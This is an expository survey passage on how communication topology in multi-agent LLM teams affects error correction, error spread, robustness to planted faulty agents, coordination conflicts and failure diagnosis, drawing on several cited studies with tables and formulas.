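Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, measured both rates for several topologies with the same agents. They combined four small open models with five prompting styles, which gave 20 agents, and ran them independently, in a full debate with one revision, and in three other arrangements:

- In the chain, each agent reads all earlier answers, in a random order of agents.
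- In the hub, 19 agents answer alone and one reads their answers.
- In the tree, which uses 15 agents, eight answer alone, and the others each read two answers from the level below.

In every arrangement, a vote of all the agents decides the result. The hub agent therefore has only one of 20 votes, unlike the central agent in a centralized system.

The table shows the correction rate followed by the corruption rate, both in percent and measured against the same agent's answer in the independent run. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

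| | Debate | Chain | Tree | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.7 / 5.9 | 54.5 / 6.1 | 43.7 / 6.6 | 24.9 / 6.0 |
| TriviaQA | 39.6 / 5.4 | 35.1 / 7.1 | 31.5 / 5.6 | 15.9 / 6.3 |
| BBH | 28.7 / 15.0 | 28.9 / 15.7 | 24.3 / 17.2 | 19.8 / 13.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 20.2 / 19.2 | 21.8 / 21.5 | 17.0 / 22.0 | 12.7 / 17.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 11.1 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 31.7 | 7.5 / 30.5 | 6.0 / 23.1 |

The hub column is a rough measure of noise, because 19 of the hub's 20 agents read no messages and nearly all the changes come from sampling a second answer. In that column, a quarter of the wrong GSM8K answers became right. Debate and the chain corrected more than twice as many and turned hardly any more right answers wrong, so the messages clearly helped individual agents on GSM8K.

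On TruthfulQA, debate and the chain raised the correction rate by only 3 to 5 points over the hub, while the chain raised the corruption rate by almost 9 points. This is probably because agents make different arithmetic mistakes, which another agent can check, but share the same misconceptions. The chain still raised the average agent's accuracy by 0.6 points, because only about a fifth of the first answers were right, so few could be corrupted.

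Debate improved individual agents more than it improved their vote. On GSM8K, it raised the average agent's accuracy by 5.9 points, but the vote scored 94.7 percent with and without debate. Debate raised the vote's accuracy from 41.5 to 46.9 percent on MMLU-Pro and from 72.5 to 76.0 percent on BBH. The evidence for a real advantage is weak, because each benchmark had only about 100 test questions, each run three times, and debate made twice as many model calls.

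### Why agreement means less after communication

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 0.6 chance of being right. If all five agree, their answer is right with probability

0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) = 0.88.

If four of the five agents copy the first, all five always agree, but their answer is right with probability 0.6. Agents that answer independently can also be unanimous, so judging how reliable a unanimous vote is requires a record of which agents read which answers.

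For example, in the problem about the painter in the logs from Li, He and colleagues, four agents answered 49. The solver had multiplied 7 rooms by 7 hours, and the analyst had subtracted 35 hours from 84, each having seen only the question. The programmer had read the analyst's solution, and the inspector had read both the analyst's and the programmer's, so only the solver's and analyst's answers were certainly independent.

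Huang, Li and colleagues estimated how much communication increases the correlation between agents' errors. For two agents with different models and prompts that didn't communicate, the correlation between whether each was right was about 0.35. Debate raised it by 0.12 and the chain by 0.18. With these correlations, 20 agents are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes without communication, 2.0 after debate and 1.8 in a chain, according to the formula for effective votes that Nguyen and colleagues use. Longer debates can remove nearly all independence. In experiments by Batra and colleagues, three agents were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent votes after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that had revised alone.

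Communication can make the size of a majority a better or worse guide to accuracy. Huang, Li and colleagues compared the winning answer's share of the votes with how often it was right. The average gap was 18.0 points for independent agents, 19.5 for the chain and 14.6 for debate. Vote share can understate or overstate accuracy. On GSM8K, independent agents scattered their wrong votes over many numbers, so even a modest majority was usually right and its vote share understated its accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the chain produced large majorities for wrong answers. An 80 percent majority can therefore be more reliable on one task than on another.

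They then trained a small network to estimate whether the team is right by comparing its answers with those the same agents gave without communicating. This reduced the average gap to 5.6 points, though rescaling the vote shares alone reduced it to 7.0. The network was much better at distinguishing right results from wrong ones. Using it to pick one of the five arrangements' answers to each question gave an average accuracy of 67.2 percent, compared with 65.2 for the best fixed arrangement on each benchmark. But the system has to run all five arrangements first, which is a lot of computation for a gain of two points.

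### Planting one error and following it

An evaluator can trace how errors spread by planting one at a known point, since counting changed answers doesn't reveal where an error started. In the chain that solves the problem about the baker's rolls, the software replaces agent 2's result, 18, with 54. The evaluator records whether each later agent received the 54, used it in a calculation, repeated it or corrected it. Runs with the original 18 show what the team does without the planted error. Planting similar errors at the other agents shows where in the chain an error does the most damage. Each version needs several runs.

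This measures the spread of an error more directly than the error factors of 4.4 to 17.2 that Kim and colleagues derived from execution records.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, model a planted error like an infection. In a simple version, an agent that repeats the error passes it to each of its k neighbors with probability a, so it passes the error to ak agents on average. The error tends to spread if ak is above 1 and to die out if ak is below 1.

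Fewer links therefore limit errors, but they also give each agent fewer answers to compare. If 32 agents are each independently right with probability 0.65, each has to read at least 16 others' answers for a majority to be right 90 percent of the time. If a is 0.04, errors die out when agents have fewer than 25 neighbors, so a graph with 16 to 24 neighbors per agent meets both requirements. If a is 0.08, the limit falls to 12.5 neighbors, which is too few to reach 90 percent accuracy.

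To test the method, Niu and colleagues planted a false answer among six Grok 4.3 agents with two, four or five neighbors each. On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbors adopted it, a third of those that received it in each setup. The experiment's design determined this share. The prompts stated how reliable each source was, and the model always followed the more reliable one. The planted answer's reliability was given as 0.80, and two of the six agents had less reliable information of their own. The experiment demonstrates the tracking procedure, but it doesn't measure how easily agents believe ordinary mistakes.

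Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how wrong and right answers spread among six GPT-3.5 agents connected in graphs ranging from complete to a chain. On 500 MMLU questions that the team had answered correctly, they made one agent give a wrong answer. On 500 that the team had answered incorrectly, they gave one agent the right answer. Planted errors had up to 19 percent less effect on the final result in the chain than in the complete graph. But planted right answers also had the least effect in the chain, and about 10 percent more in the complete graph. Teams connected by graphs of medium density were the most accurate.

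### Faulty agents in linear, flat and hierarchical teams

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about chains in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. Averaged over four tasks and two models, scores fell by 23.7 points in linear teams (chains), 10.5 in flat teams, where agents communicate as equals, and 5.5 in hierarchical teams, where one agent ranks above the others.

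The table shows HumanEval scores with GPT-3.5 before and after they inserted errors into a fifth of the lines in the faulty agent's messages.

| System | Structure | Normal | With errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 50.0% | 26.8% | 23.2 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 76.2% | 40.9% | 35.3 |
| CAMEL | Flat | 62.2% | 29.3% | 32.9 |
| SPP | Flat | 65.2% | 34.8% | 30.4 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 62.2% | 53.7% | 8.5 |
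| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 72.6% | 49.4% | 23.2 |

Only MAD, a debate between two agents with a judge, withstood the errors well. AgentVerse, which is also hierarchical, lost the same number of points as the linear MetaGPT.

Duplicated work explains these results better than the shape of the graph does. In both linear teams, the faulty agent wrote the code, so the later agents had only its program to work from. In MAD, the judge also saw a solution from a non-faulty debater. The chain Shen and colleagues tested is protected in the same way, because all six of its agents answer the whole question.

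Faults did more damage in coding than in mathematics. Across both models and both kinds of fault, scores fell by 22.6 points on HumanEval and by 9.9 points on a set of 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps. Part of this difference is due to the lower starting scores in mathematics. As a share of starting scores, the losses were 31 percent in coding and 23 percent in mathematics.

A more controlled comparison on the arithmetic questions used four agents in a star or a complete graph. Depending on the kind of fault, accuracy fell from 36 percent to 30 or 28 in the star, and from 28 percent to 20 or 16 in the complete graph. With 50 questions, the star lost only one or two fewer correct answers than the complete graph.

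The faulty agent's role also matters. AgentVerse scored 16 percent on the arithmetic questions when Huang, Zhou and colleagues rewrote only the solver's instructions, 14 percent when they rewrote the solver's and the critic's, and 2 percent when they rewrote the solver's and the planner's. A faulty planner probably does more damage because its plan misdirects every agent that follows it, whereas the other agents can still solve the problem despite a faulty critic.

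Checks recovered most of the losses. In Self-collaboration, rewriting the programmer's instructions lowered the HumanEval score from 76.2 to 43.3 percent. The score rose back to 75.0 percent when every agent was told to challenge what it received and an extra agent inspected all messages. Running the code also caught some errors without any discussion. The same system scored 75.6 percent when the inserted errors were syntax errors, but only 40.9 percent when they were logic errors that still let the program run.

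These recovery rates probably overstate how often agents recover from ordinary mistakes. The healthy agents would often not make a planted error themselves, so they have a good chance of noticing it. But an inspector that runs the same model as the other agents may make the same mistakes they do.

### When agents overwrite each other's work

Some failures involve no wrong reasoning. Two programming agents may each write a correct function and save it to the same file, so one version is lost. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares such failures with familiar problems in networks of computers.

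Teams of one to five agents received 20 small programming tasks. In some teams, called centralized, each agent received fixed tasks in advance. In the others, called decentralized, the agents divided the tasks among themselves by exchanging messages. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2.

| Median | Tasks assigned in advance | Agents divide the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
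| Failed tests during the work | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The agents that divided the work themselves edited the same file at the same time, replaced files that others had finished, and started tasks before the code those tasks depended on existed. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds without completing anything. Their one advantage was that a fast agent could take over unfinished work from a slow one, but this reduced the waiting time by only about a second, far too little to make up for these problems.

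Fixed assignment avoids these conflicts, but it can't speed up work that has to happen in order. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, s agents can be at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as one. Five agents can reach 3.6 times the speed if p is 0.9, but only 1.2 times if p is 0.2. On the mostly sequential tasks, teams with fixed assignments used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and were only 1.13 times as fast.

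The experiment shows the value of a clear division of labor more than the value of a central agent. The experimenters assigned the work themselves, so no model could divide it badly or misread a worker's report.

### Wrong reasoning, lost messages and missing checks

To diagnose a failed run, an evaluator has to separate mistakes in reasoning from mistakes in communication. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 kinds of failure, developed from 150 execution records, in three groups: faults in the system's design or instructions, misalignment between agents, and faulty or missing verification. Expert annotators agreed closely on how to apply the list (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

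In the rolls problem, the same wrong answer, 49, can have different causes. If agent 2 confuses the rolls sold with the rolls left, its reasoning is wrong. If it finds 18 but leaves the number out of its message, it has withheld information. If the message contains 18 and agent 3 calculates with 54 anyway, agent 3 has ignored its input. In each case, verification also fails if agent 4 approves 49 without checking it. A better model might fix the first mistake and a stricter message format the second, while a proper check could catch all three. The three groups don't include a separate category for ordinary reasoning errors, so anyone evaluating agent teams on mathematics should record those as well.

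In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this list to test whether different topologies fail in characteristic ways. In 851 records, layered pipelines tended to lose information between stages, and centralized systems to have verification problems. Systems whose agents all shared a message pool drifted from the original requirements. The association between topology and type of failure was far too strong to be chance.

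However, each topology in these records came from a single software framework. All the pipelines were ChatDev, all the centralized systems were Magentic and all the message pools were MetaGPT, so the differences between topologies could come from the frameworks' prompts or tasks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report similar patterns in 408 runs of all four topologies on the same software, but most of those runs contained planted faults, which partly determine the kind of failure.

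Another experiment tested whether knowing the topology helps a language model diagnose failures. The score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed failures and false alarms. A small GPT model improved from 0.17 to 0.35 when it received the topology, a description of its typical faults and how often each fault had occurred in earlier records. GPT-5.4 improved only from 0.37 to 0.40. On a second collection with other frameworks and planted faults, the gains were 0.02 and 0.04. The small model's large gain may come mostly from knowing which failures are common in the first collection's three frameworks.

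Even the best of these scores is too low to rely on, and *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models assign different causes to the same failed run. An evaluator can test a suspected cause by correcting one message and rerunning the later agents several times. If agent 3 receives 18 instead of 54 and the team now usually answers 13, the message caused the failure. If the team still answers 49, the cause is later in the chain.
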